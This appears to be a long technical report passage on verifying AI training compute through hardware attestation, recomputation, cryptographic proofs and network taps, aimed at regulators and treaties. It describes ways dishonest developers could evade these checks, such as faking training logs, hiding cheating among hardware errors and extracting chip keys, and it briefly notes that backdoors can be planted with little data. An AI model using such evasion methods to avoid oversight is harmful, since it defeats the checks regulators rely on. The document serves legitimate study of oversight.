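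A rack is still small compared with a training run. Site 3's 2,000 GPUs would fill 28 racks, and a 10,000-GPU run would need 139. Nertney and Gilson mention an NVIDIA method for joining several machines. They also mention that implementations are inconsistent among suppliers and that the standards for judging attestation reports have gaps. Independent tests have covered much smaller systems. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that two separate groups of four Blackwell GPUs passed attestation at the same time with encrypted links, but a software bug prevented tests of computation on eight.

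Large systems also need attestation to be very reliable. If one check in a thousand failed in error, checking 10,000 GPUs would produce about ten false alarms. Trusted Computing Group warns that a false signal could lead operators to reject hardware worth millions, and that the largest AI machines have almost no spare parts. If false alarms came every day, the operator and its regulator would soon learn to ignore them.

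### The cost in speed

Protected training used to be impractically slow. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that protected training took 8.68 times as long as normal training on average with four GPUs, and 41.64 times as long in the worst case. Bundling the messages between GPUs into larger packets still left it about three times slower than normal training.

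Confidential computing performs much better on Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) ran the same jobs with this protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Training job on eight B200s | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
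| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, partly active, 16-bit or 8-bit not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic hardly slowed down, and nearly all the delay came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Running a finished model slowed by only 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings, but by 30 to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in good results, but the paired design of the tests makes the figures fairly convincing. At a 13% slowdown, a 24-day training run would take about 27 days.

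This assumes that the slowdown stays the same across many servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. The slowdown could well be worse, because the protected mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory. Data must instead go through the CPUs, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. An ordinary cluster exchanges gradients at every step, so it may lose a good deal of time this way.

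Protecting traffic between sites should slow low-communication training much less. A compressed update for Covenant-72B was about 2 gigabytes, which would take 0.2 seconds on that path, and each round lasted more than 20 minutes. The protection would therefore add very little time to the dispersed runs that are hardest to oversee by other means.

### Attesting each step of a federated run

An ordinary attestation describes a machine when it starts, but an auditor of a finished model wants to know what happened afterwards, in every round and at every site. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that records this for federated training.

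Their design also requires less of the hardware. Existing systems depend on secrets in the protected memory, such as the key for an encrypted connection. Researchers have often extracted such secrets through side channels (indirect clues such as timing), and anyone who has the key can impersonate the protected program. Guo and colleagues replace the usual environment with an *exclave*, which protects integrity but not secrecy, so the operator can read everything inside but can't alter it. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor.

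Each round consists of several tasks, such as training at a site, adding random noise to protect individual records in its data, and averaging at a central server. The exclave for each task issues a signed record:

record = (hash of inputs, hash of code, hash of outputs)

An auditor can link the records without seeing the data, by matching the hashes of one task's outputs to the hashes of the next task's inputs. Suppose site 3 receives weights with hash a1, trains on a dataset with hash d3 and produces weights with hash b7. The server's record for that round must then list b7 among its inputs. If someone alters the weights on the way, the hashes will not match. If the server leaves out site 3's contribution, no record will list b7 as an input. If site 3 changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash will no longer be d3.

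The system detects deviations but can't prevent them, and any participant can refuse to produce records. It tolerates any number of dishonest participants, even if they work together, as long as none of them physically extracts a key from the security processor.

Guo and colleagues could not build a true exclave because that requires changes to AMD's proprietary firmware. Instead, they used a software substitute for the security processor on existing AMD machines, which gives slightly weaker security at a similar speed. With four participants, the system slowed the training of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by less than 10%. The largest slowdown was 11%, for a very small image model. Checking simulated records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds and used 162 megabytes of storage.

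The overhead may not stay this low for a model 1,600 times larger. The test machine took 0.69 seconds to hash one gigabyte. A 200-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight is 400 gigabytes, so one hash would take 4.6 minutes at that rate, and each training record needs two hashes, one of the weights received and one of the weights produced. Sites could probably solve the problem by hashing many pieces of the model at once, but nobody has reported a test at that size.

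VerifiableFL checks claims about data and procedure, but its records could also help check whether a model crosses a compute threshold. They identify the training code, the dataset and the number of rounds, which should be enough to calculate the compute behind the finished model. The training covered by the first record would have to start from random weights, because the total would omit any compute already used to train a model of unknown origin.

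The records also don't show what the machine did the rest of the time. Each one proves that a task ran at least once, but the site could have run something else before or after it.

### Certificates that an operator cannot leave out

In an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors propose a way to close that gap. Under their scheme, the system software on every AI chip and CPU would produce *workload certificates*, which are signed records of each job's code, data and model.

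When loading a job, an operator would declare whether the job is training or running a model, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software would then check the declaration against what the chips do. In training, for example, the numbers declared as weights should be the ones that the GPUs repeatedly combine with one another. The software could also run required safety tests, or sign a log for the verifier to test later in a protected environment. In either case, the developer would not have to hand over its weights.

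Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose a missing certificate. The simplest is a counter in secure storage on the chip. If the counter stands at 37 and the operator hands over 36 certificates, one is missing. Another is to compare the chip time the certificates cover with the total available. Site 3's 2,000 GPUs provide 1,488,000 chip-hours in March. If its certificates cover only 24 of the 31 days, 336,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed in the Commission's example. The offline licensing described earlier is a third option.

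The approved system software must also stay in place between checks. A permanent firmware update could remove the option to turn the protection off, or a counter could advance whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The chips in a cluster would also have to check one another's certificates, because an unapproved chip among approved ones could exchange data without logging it.

Parts of this scheme already exist. Baker and colleagues point to an open-source tool that can certify which code and data produced a model, and to a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Nobody has solved the central problem of identifying the real weights and data when the operator is trying to disguise them. An honest federation could use a simple version of the scheme fairly soon, but a version that works against a determined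 state still needs research.

### Signed measurements of compute

A regulator checking only a compute threshold could ask for much less than a full certificate. Each chip could count its operations and sign the total. The example run needs 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP from each of site 3's 2,000 GPUs, so their signed totals should add up to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such reports together with signed evidence of how a cluster's chips are connected.

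Ansari compares three ways to build the meter:

- The cheapest is to adapt counters that the H100 already has for operations, data traffic and power. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they are the weakest option against a dishonest operator.
- The small security blocks proposed for licensing could also count operations. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. But each block would be physically exposed.
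- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure.

The cheapest option, metering compute with the GPU's performance counters, conflicts with existing protections. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns these counters off in its full confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. A meter for regulators would need to release coarser data, such as one total per day, which would probably reveal little about the model.

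A signed total of operations, like a licence budget, doesn't show how many models those operations were used to train. O'Gara and colleagues' signed record of connections could show which GPUs worked together inside a data centre, but it would be less useful for low-communication training over the internet.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

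### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal based on the sealed processor. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This processor could count operations, check a job against agreed rules, sign a report and, if the parties wanted, block a job that breaks the rules. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could update the rules without replacing the chip.

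Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out what this would take between states. Besides the processor and the enclosure, the parties would need a design they all trust, inspectors in the factories, secure shipping, and a register of chips that lack the device. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to compare them with the design. If they test a randomly chosen fraction p of all devices, and n of the devices have a hidden flaw, the chance of finding at least one is

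P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 flawed devices, but less than a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. To have a 95% chance of detecting the smaller batch, inspectors would need to test about 3% of production. Even that may not protect finished models, because one compromised device could be enough to get a powerful model out of the system.

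No complete flexHEG exists. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor. Some parts are further along, such as the guarantee processor, whose core could be formed from two open-source security designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra. The enclosure is less certain, since there is no equivalent of a mathematical proof for a physical seal.

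### Physical attacks and the vendor's keys

NVIDIA's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, according to its white paper. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears a dishonest administrator or a hacker, but much less reassuring when the operator owns the server and can work on it for months. In October 2025, university researchers used physical access to extract attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel system, in an attack they called TEE.fail.

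Defenders of attestation reply that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. Ansari proposes the standard nuclear inspectors apply, that tampering should leave traces. Seals, cameras and random inspections could then make up for weaknesses in the chip. This seems right for a few large data centres that admit inspectors, but these measures help much less with hundreds of small sites, and not at all with a site inspectors don't know about.

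Even with better seals, attestation would still depend on the vendor. NVIDIA issues the certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the approved measurements and runs the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. A vendor could certify a fake device or approve firmware that gives false reports. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because much of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors on the H100 produces the attestation report.

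Baker and colleagues describe some ways to reduce this dependence. The verifier could revoke the vendor's key and take over approving firmware. The two sides could also produce the list of approved measurements together, by starting an agreed version of the software in an environment that both trust. But the chip's identity key would still come from the manufacturer, and replacing it after a cryptographic failure could be as hard as replacing the licence check discussed earlier.

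### Domestic rules and treaties

For domestic regulation, trusting the vendor may be good enough. When a California regulator checks an American developer, the developer and its chip vendor have different interests. NVIDIA has little to gain from helping a customer understate its compute, and would risk its reputation with every other customer. A developer could still attack its own chips, but it would need employees to do the work and keep quiet about it. Even without a working meter, today's attestation would make lying harder than it is under self-reporting. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, while sealed processors are under development for harder cases.

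The European Commission is in a less comfortable position, because it would depend on an American company's keys to check mostly American developers. That dependence is probably acceptable for a duty to run safety tests, but it would be harder to accept if the EU and the US were in a serious dispute over the result.

A treaty between rivals can't rely on the vendor. China would have to consider that the US government might order NVIDIA to build in a hidden weakness, and the United States would have the same worry about chips from Huawei. In that case, the chip's designer, manufacturer and operator may all be working together against the verifier. Baker and colleagues add that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module, that companies rarely invite the best outside experts to attack their products, and that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Intel counted 55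 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024.

Aarne and Petrie think that rival blocs could still come to trust a chip. They could design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which is small compared with the value of a working treaty. The two-processor design seems more realistic than the joint design, because neither side has to believe the other's explanations.

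Neither design would help with the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock is now several times that number. Their alternative leaves the AI chips unchanged and puts the verification in separate devices that both sides can inspect. Ansari cites an estimate that if chip companies began work on secure metering in 2027, coverage would become widespread between 2032 and 2035.

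## Checking training by recomputation and cryptographic proof

Attestation depends on keys stored inside chips. *Recomputation*, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the result matches, needs no such keys and works on chips already in use. It does require the developer to keep many more records than usual and to show its data and weights to whoever reruns the work. A cryptographic proof could keep the data and weights secret, but nobody can yet produce one for a large training run.

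### The basic protocol

Take the federation's example run again, with 200 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens, and divide it into 10,000 equal segments. Each covers 840 million tokens and takes 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. The check has five steps:

1. Before training, the prover commits to the code, the settings, the order of the data and the random seeds.
2. At the end of each segment, it saves a checkpoint and commits to that too. A checkpoint holds the weights and everything else needed to continue training from that point.
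3. Once the prover can no longer change its commitments, the verifier draws some segments at random.
4. The prover hands over the starting checkpoint and the data for each of these segments, and the verifier checks their hashes.
5. The verifier runs each segment again and compares the result with the checkpoint the prover committed to.

Each segment must start from exactly the checkpoint where the previous one ended. The first must start from random weights, as with VerifiableFL's records, and the last must end with the finished model.

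The random draw of segments to check has to come after the commitments, because a prover who knew it in advance could compute only those segments honestly. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) takes its random numbers from the next block of a blockchain, which does not exist yet when the prover commits. It draws after each pass through the data, so that the prover can delete the checkpoints it no longer needs, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, if the total number of draws is fixed and most have already happened, a dishonest prover knows it can cheat fairly safely for the rest of the run.

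### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false. A randomly drawn segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, so k independent draws are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of drawing at least one false segment therefore has the same form as an inspector's chance of finding a flawed device:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of missing every false segment is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so P is about 95%. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f samples, however long the run is.

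Repeating 300 of the 10,000 segments takes 3% of the original compute, or 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP. At the speed in the Commission's H100 example, 1,000 chips could do that in about a week. If the run were divided into 100,000 shorter segments, repeating 300 would take 0.3% of the original compute, but the prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Based on Douillard and colleagues' memory figures, one checkpoint of this model is about 2.2 terabytes, so 10,000 fill 22 petabytes and 100,000 fill 220. The prover could save fewer checkpoints and recreate the others when needed, provided its hardware gives exactly the same result each time.

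The formula gives the chance of drawing a false segment, which equals the chance of catching the prover only if every false segment fails when replayed. If half of them pass, 300 samples detect a 1% false share with 78% probability instead of 95%. The formula also does not cover work that the prover never declared, since an undeclared run has no segments to draw.

A 1% gap matters more under some rules than others. In the example run it amounts to 10²³ FLOP, which hardly matters for the European threshold but equals the fine-tuning limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Sampling is also a poor way to find small, deliberate changes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If those points are all in one of 10,000 segments, a sample of 300 segments has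 a 3% chance of including it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 2,700 training runs of tiny models (100,000 to 500,000 parameters), and the detection rate for fabricated segments roughly matched the formula. They also tried a check that takes less compute, which compared statistics of the submitted run's gradients with those of the verifier's own run. It caught strong tampering, but a fabricated run that reused genuine statistics passed every statistical detector they tried and was caught only by recomputation.

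### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits adds 100 and 0.4 and rounds to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

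Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's normally don't. Each platform also has its own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on each.

Many programs have a "deterministic" mode, but it usually makes results repeatable only on the same setup. In PyTorch, the most common training software, the guarantee covers one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Results also depend on the number of chips, which is a problem for a verifier who wants to repeat the work on a smaller cluster. In *CertiSum* (2026), Rhyner, Gao and colleagues moved a model from two GPUs to four and counted how many of its next-token predictions changed. With 4-bit arithmetic,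 18 times as many changed as with 16-bit. Developers are adopting smaller number formats to save money, so the problem is likely to grow.

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to accept a segment if the replayed weights are within a set tolerance of the declared ones. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe setting this tolerance above the difference between honest replays but far below the distance between two separately trained models. A dishonest prover can exploit the gap between the honest difference and the tolerance.

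### Proof-of-learning and its repairs

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing a series of checkpoints and recomputing some of the steps between them. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a way of proving ownership of a model. Developers prove that they did the training by showing a valid log of it, which someone who stole the finished model cannot do. For this purpose, it's enough that faking a log takes at least as much work as training.

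Researchers soon found ways to fake a proof-of-learning with less compute than honest training, beginning with *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). An attacker can start from weights close to the finished model and claim that they are random. They can also alter or reorder the data to push each update in a chosen direction. Because the verifier uses a fixed tolerance, an attacker can place fake checkpoints so close together that almost any replay lands within the limit. The original scheme also rechecked only the largest updates to save compute, so an attacker could work out which ones to do honestly.

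A regulator has a harder problem than a model's owner, because a developer with something to hide may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to handle such a developer. They called the task *proof-of-training-data* and made three main changes.

They judge the error in a replay relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, which makes closely spaced fake checkpoints useless. They also calculate the random seed from the data itself:

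seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, the d's are the pieces of training data, r is a number the developer chooses, and ∘ joins the strings. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Any change to the data changes both, so an attacker can't design data to steer a particular step.

The third change is a cheap test of whether training on the declared data really took place. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly does better on text it has just seen. They measure this as

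M = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared text

M should rise sharply at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that text. The test needs no retraining, and with 1% of the data the new checks use about 1.3% of the original run's compute.

In experiments with GPT-2, this test exposed logs joined together from two different runs, checkpoints calculated by interpolation, and declared data that the developer had left out of training. It couldn't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Recomputation did detect it, even when the addition was only 5% of one segment. This matters because enforcing a compute threshold requires detecting undeclared extra training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could still go undetected. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data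 don't exist yet when the developer has to fix the seed.

### Making replays match exactly

If honest replays always gave identical results, the verifier could reject any difference. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) achieves identical results with RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions. Multiplying two large matrices means calculating millions of separate sums. RepOps lets a chip work on many sums at once but adds the terms within each sum in the same order on every chip.

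Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding instead. A 4-bit number has so few digits that a chip's ordinary 32-bit sum is often exact, and an exact sum is the same in any order. Their software checks where this holds and uses a slower exact method elsewhere. Over 200 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced bit-for-bit identical results.

OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, is the most complete demonstration so far. Donaghy and colleagues, who like most of the Verde team work at the company Gensyn, trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s for about four weeks. They hashed the state of the run at every step and published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get the same hash. No one could repeat all 85,000 or so steps on a home machine, so the plan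 is for many auditors to repeat a few each. The run used about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about 1/2,600 of the European threshold.

Making training repeatable on a single setup adds much less overhead. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a frontier training system with deterministic operations at "minimal performance overhead". Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100s. Most of the slowdown comes from attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, found that deterministic attention could cut throughput by up to 37.9%, and recovered part of the loss with better scheduling.

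| System | Where results match exactly | Test | Training time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core, per Rhyner and colleagues | Same setup | 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic | 1.02 times |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Same setup | 7 billion parameters, 8 H100s | 1.02 to 1.08 times |
| Rhyner and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD chips | 8 to 14 billion parameters, 4-bit | 1.12 to 1.6 times |
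| Arun and colleagues | Different NVIDIA chips | 1 billion parameters, one GPU, 32-bit | 1.7 times (A100), 4.7 times (T4) |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors | 1.6 billion parameters, 8 to 48 H100s, 8-bit | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

A regulator that can use the same chips in the same arrangement as the developer can therefore replay training exactly with a few per cent overhead. The methods with higher overhead are for verifiers who can't, such as a government that distrusts the other side's hardware and wants to repeat the work on its own machines. The last row leaves out some drawbacks. For OPEN-1B, hashing the state took another 6 seconds in a step of about 28 seconds, and training in 8-bit arithmetic to save time gave a slightly worse model.

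Exact matching also makes the check sensitive to hardware faults. Chips occasionally make undetected errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of these in a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B. If 120 of a run's 10,000 segments each contained one error, a sample of 300 segments would include about three or four of them. An inspector therefore can't treat one mismatch as proof of cheating, and a dishonest developer could pass off a few false segments as faults.

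### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a replay doesn't match, each side can blame the other's machine. Verde, the system for which Arun and colleagues built RepOps, settles such disputes with very little computing. Suppose two parties have run the same 8,000 training steps and reached different weights:

1. Each sends a referee the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The first pair that differs narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
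2. Both repeat those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. One more round leaves a single step.
3. Each lists every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The first difference between the lists identifies one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.
4. The referee settles that one point. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there, the definition of the model decides. If they disagree about an input, the earlier hashes decide. Only if they disagree about the output does the referee have to do the calculation.

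With 20 checkpoints per round, the parties repeat less than 6% of the original training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If at least one party is honest, the referee always accepts the honest result. But if both give the same false answer, there is no dispute and the referee doesn't detect the error.

Arun and colleagues designed Verde for customers who rent computing power and give the same job to two or more providers. Duplicating the work at least doubles the cost, so nobody would use Verde for an entire run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It seems better suited to the few segments where an inspector's replay disagrees with an operator's record. A treaty body with hardly any chips of its own could then decide who was right. The tests in Verde used one GPU at a time and 32-bit arithmetic, which large developers rarely use for most of their training. OPEN-1B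 has since shown that the same approach to reproducible arithmetic works on 48 GPUs and with smaller number formats.

### Who repeats the work

Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to disclose its training data, code and weights, and the verifier needs hardware that can run the segments. A company might accept this from its own government, but rival states probably would not from each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, and calls this "a tall order".

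Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the hardware the verifier needs. The developer repeats a chosen segment on its own cluster and commits to more closely spaced checkpoints, and the verifier then checks a few of the smaller pieces. If a segment in the example run were divided into 100 pieces, each would take about six hours of H100 time to check. The verifier would still need enough memory for the whole model and would still see the weights.

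### Proofs that hide the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For training, the statement would be that the committed weights result from running a declared procedure on a committed dataset. The developer constructs the proof, and the verifier can often check it in less than a second.

Constructing a cryptographic proof of training is extremely slow because the developer has to translate every arithmetic operation into equations. According to Arun and colleagues, it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the original computation. Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving training, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving the 85,000 steps of OPEN-1B one after another would take 2.4 years, and OPEN-1B is much larger than the model in Kaizen's test.

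Researchers have made progress by narrowing what they prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. Proving each step took 17 to 31 seconds, and a laptop could check 10,000 steps together in 0.13 seconds. ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets a developer prove once that its weights came from a committed dataset, then answer later questions about the weights or the dataset.

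*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs, without covering its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the proof shows how well the model does on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, since the developer can't tune the model to tests it hasn't seen. But it can't enforce a compute threshold, because the same weights would give the same result however much computation had gone into them.

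### A design for frontier runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of frontier training are feasible if combined with sampling. In their design, the developer first commits to the model's structure, starting weights and data. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. An auditor later picks a step, one set of results and some random entries in that set. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and proves that the values it supplies match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic leading to the chosen entries is correct.

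The calculation is the same as for segments. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Checking entries instead of proving the whole computation reduces the work by a factor of roughly 100,000. Unlike earlier systems, which prove a simplified version of the arithmetic, this one would cover the operations the GPU performed.

Each proof could also carry a running total of compute:

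F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ limit

Here F(t) is the total after step t. The regulator would learn that the run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without seeing the model's structure. For a $100 million run like that of Llama 3.1-405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would cost $2 million to $10 million. They think a working version could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for new verification chips.

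Proving a full step would still be slow. By their figures, it involves 2.6 × 10¹³ equations and would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. Most challenges would therefore have to test only a small part of a step.

The design also needs evidence from outside the developer's records, because the developer could make up a computation with mutually consistent hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want the auditor to record the traffic between servers, so that the proofs have to match data that crossed the network. These recordings would miss traffic inside each server.

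They list 13 unsolved problems, some of which could sink the plan:

- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model using a GPU's real arithmetic. The target is a model with one million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol.
- There is no standard way to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the model, because the communication software can arrange them differently in each run.
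- The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parameters for each token.
- It assumes that the auditor can observe every link between servers. When several organisations train together, different parties control different links, and nobody has worked out how to combine their records.

The last of these rules out federations and decentralised networks for now. The cost estimates also come from calculations and small tests, not from a working system. The argument that sampling can make proofs affordable is convincing, but a three-year timeline looks optimistic because the central step has not yet worked even for a tiny model.

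### How networks check their contributors

Decentralised networks already check work from strangers, because they pay for it and some contributors would take the money without doing the work. Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, checks the outside machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Each machine sends the text it generates with a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. A validator feeds the text through the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for differences between GPUs.

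Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator already has the whole text and doesn't have to produce it token by token. The validator can also check only a random sample, since contributors don't know which attempts it will choose and lose money if it finds a false one. In *TOPLOC*'s (2025) tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

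Covenant-72B needed a different check because its contributors sent updates to the weights. Its scoring program, Gauntlet, measures the model's loss before and after applying a contributor's update, on a small batch of text from that contributor's assigned data and on a small batch of other text. If the update lowers the loss more on the other text, the contributor receives a negative score, because they probably copied someone else's work. Lidin and colleagues also scale each update by its size so that no contributor can dominate the average.

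Both methods protect the network from contributors who do too little work, whereas a regulator enforcing a compute threshold is concerned that someone has done more than they declared. Gauntlet would even reward undeclared work, because a useful update earns a good score whether or not the data behind it were declared. In a simulation in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), a contributor who trained on 800,000 tokens per round clearly outscored one who trained on the usual 400,000. TOPLOC is stricter about which model produced a text, but it doesn't show what else the machine was doing or what the network later did with the text.

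The network also runs these checks itself and chooses the validator, the rules and which records to keep, so a good score is no more independent than a company's internal audit. If the organisers trained a larger model than they had declared, Gauntlet would help them do it efficiently.

Recomputation could fill part of this gap. It works well for low-communication training because one node's work in one round is a natural segment to recompute. In Covenant-72B, each node processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and the whole run had about 93,000 such segments. An auditor with one server of eight B200s could recompute 300 of them in roughly 100 hours.

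For that to work, each node would have to commit to its data, its seeds and its store of unsent changes. The nodes would also need reproducible arithmetic, or the auditor would have to allow a tolerance. These requirements would be hard to enforce in an open network, since a contributor can leave at any time and take the records with them.

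## Evidence from network taps and power measurements

Recomputation tests only the work a prover has declared, and attestation depends on keys inside chips that a rival government may not trust. Some researchers therefore want evidence from devices that the verifier supplies and attaches outside the AI chips. A *network tap* copies the data passing through a cable, and a power or current meter records how much electricity the machines draw. Engineers could fit both to hardware already in use.

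*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the most detailed design of this kind. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the operator and its government work together against a foreign verifier that wants to steal the operator's secrets. For three decades, arms-control researchers have tried to build electronics that rival states could both trust to inspect nuclear weapons, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. AI chips are far more complicated, and a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip without changing its layout. Cankaya also wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than a hundredth.

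### From the cable to the sealed room

The tap sits on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The group may be a few hundred chips or a whole data centre, but its only links to the outside must be ones with taps. Suppose a server in the group answers a user's question. The system records this in five steps:

1. The question enters and the answer leaves through the tapped cable, mixed with all the other traffic.
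2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches, without interpreting it.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same ones. Both store them and note when they arrived.
4. The operator computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.

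The hashes work as commitments, so the operator can no longer change its account of what crossed the cable. The checking happens later, in a sealed room inside the data centre:

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
2. The operator sends the matching data into the room, with the details needed to repeat the work.
3. At least three sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation.
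4. The machines also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether it was training or just running an approved model.
5. If all the machines agree, the result leaves the room and both sides receive a copy. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the machines checked.

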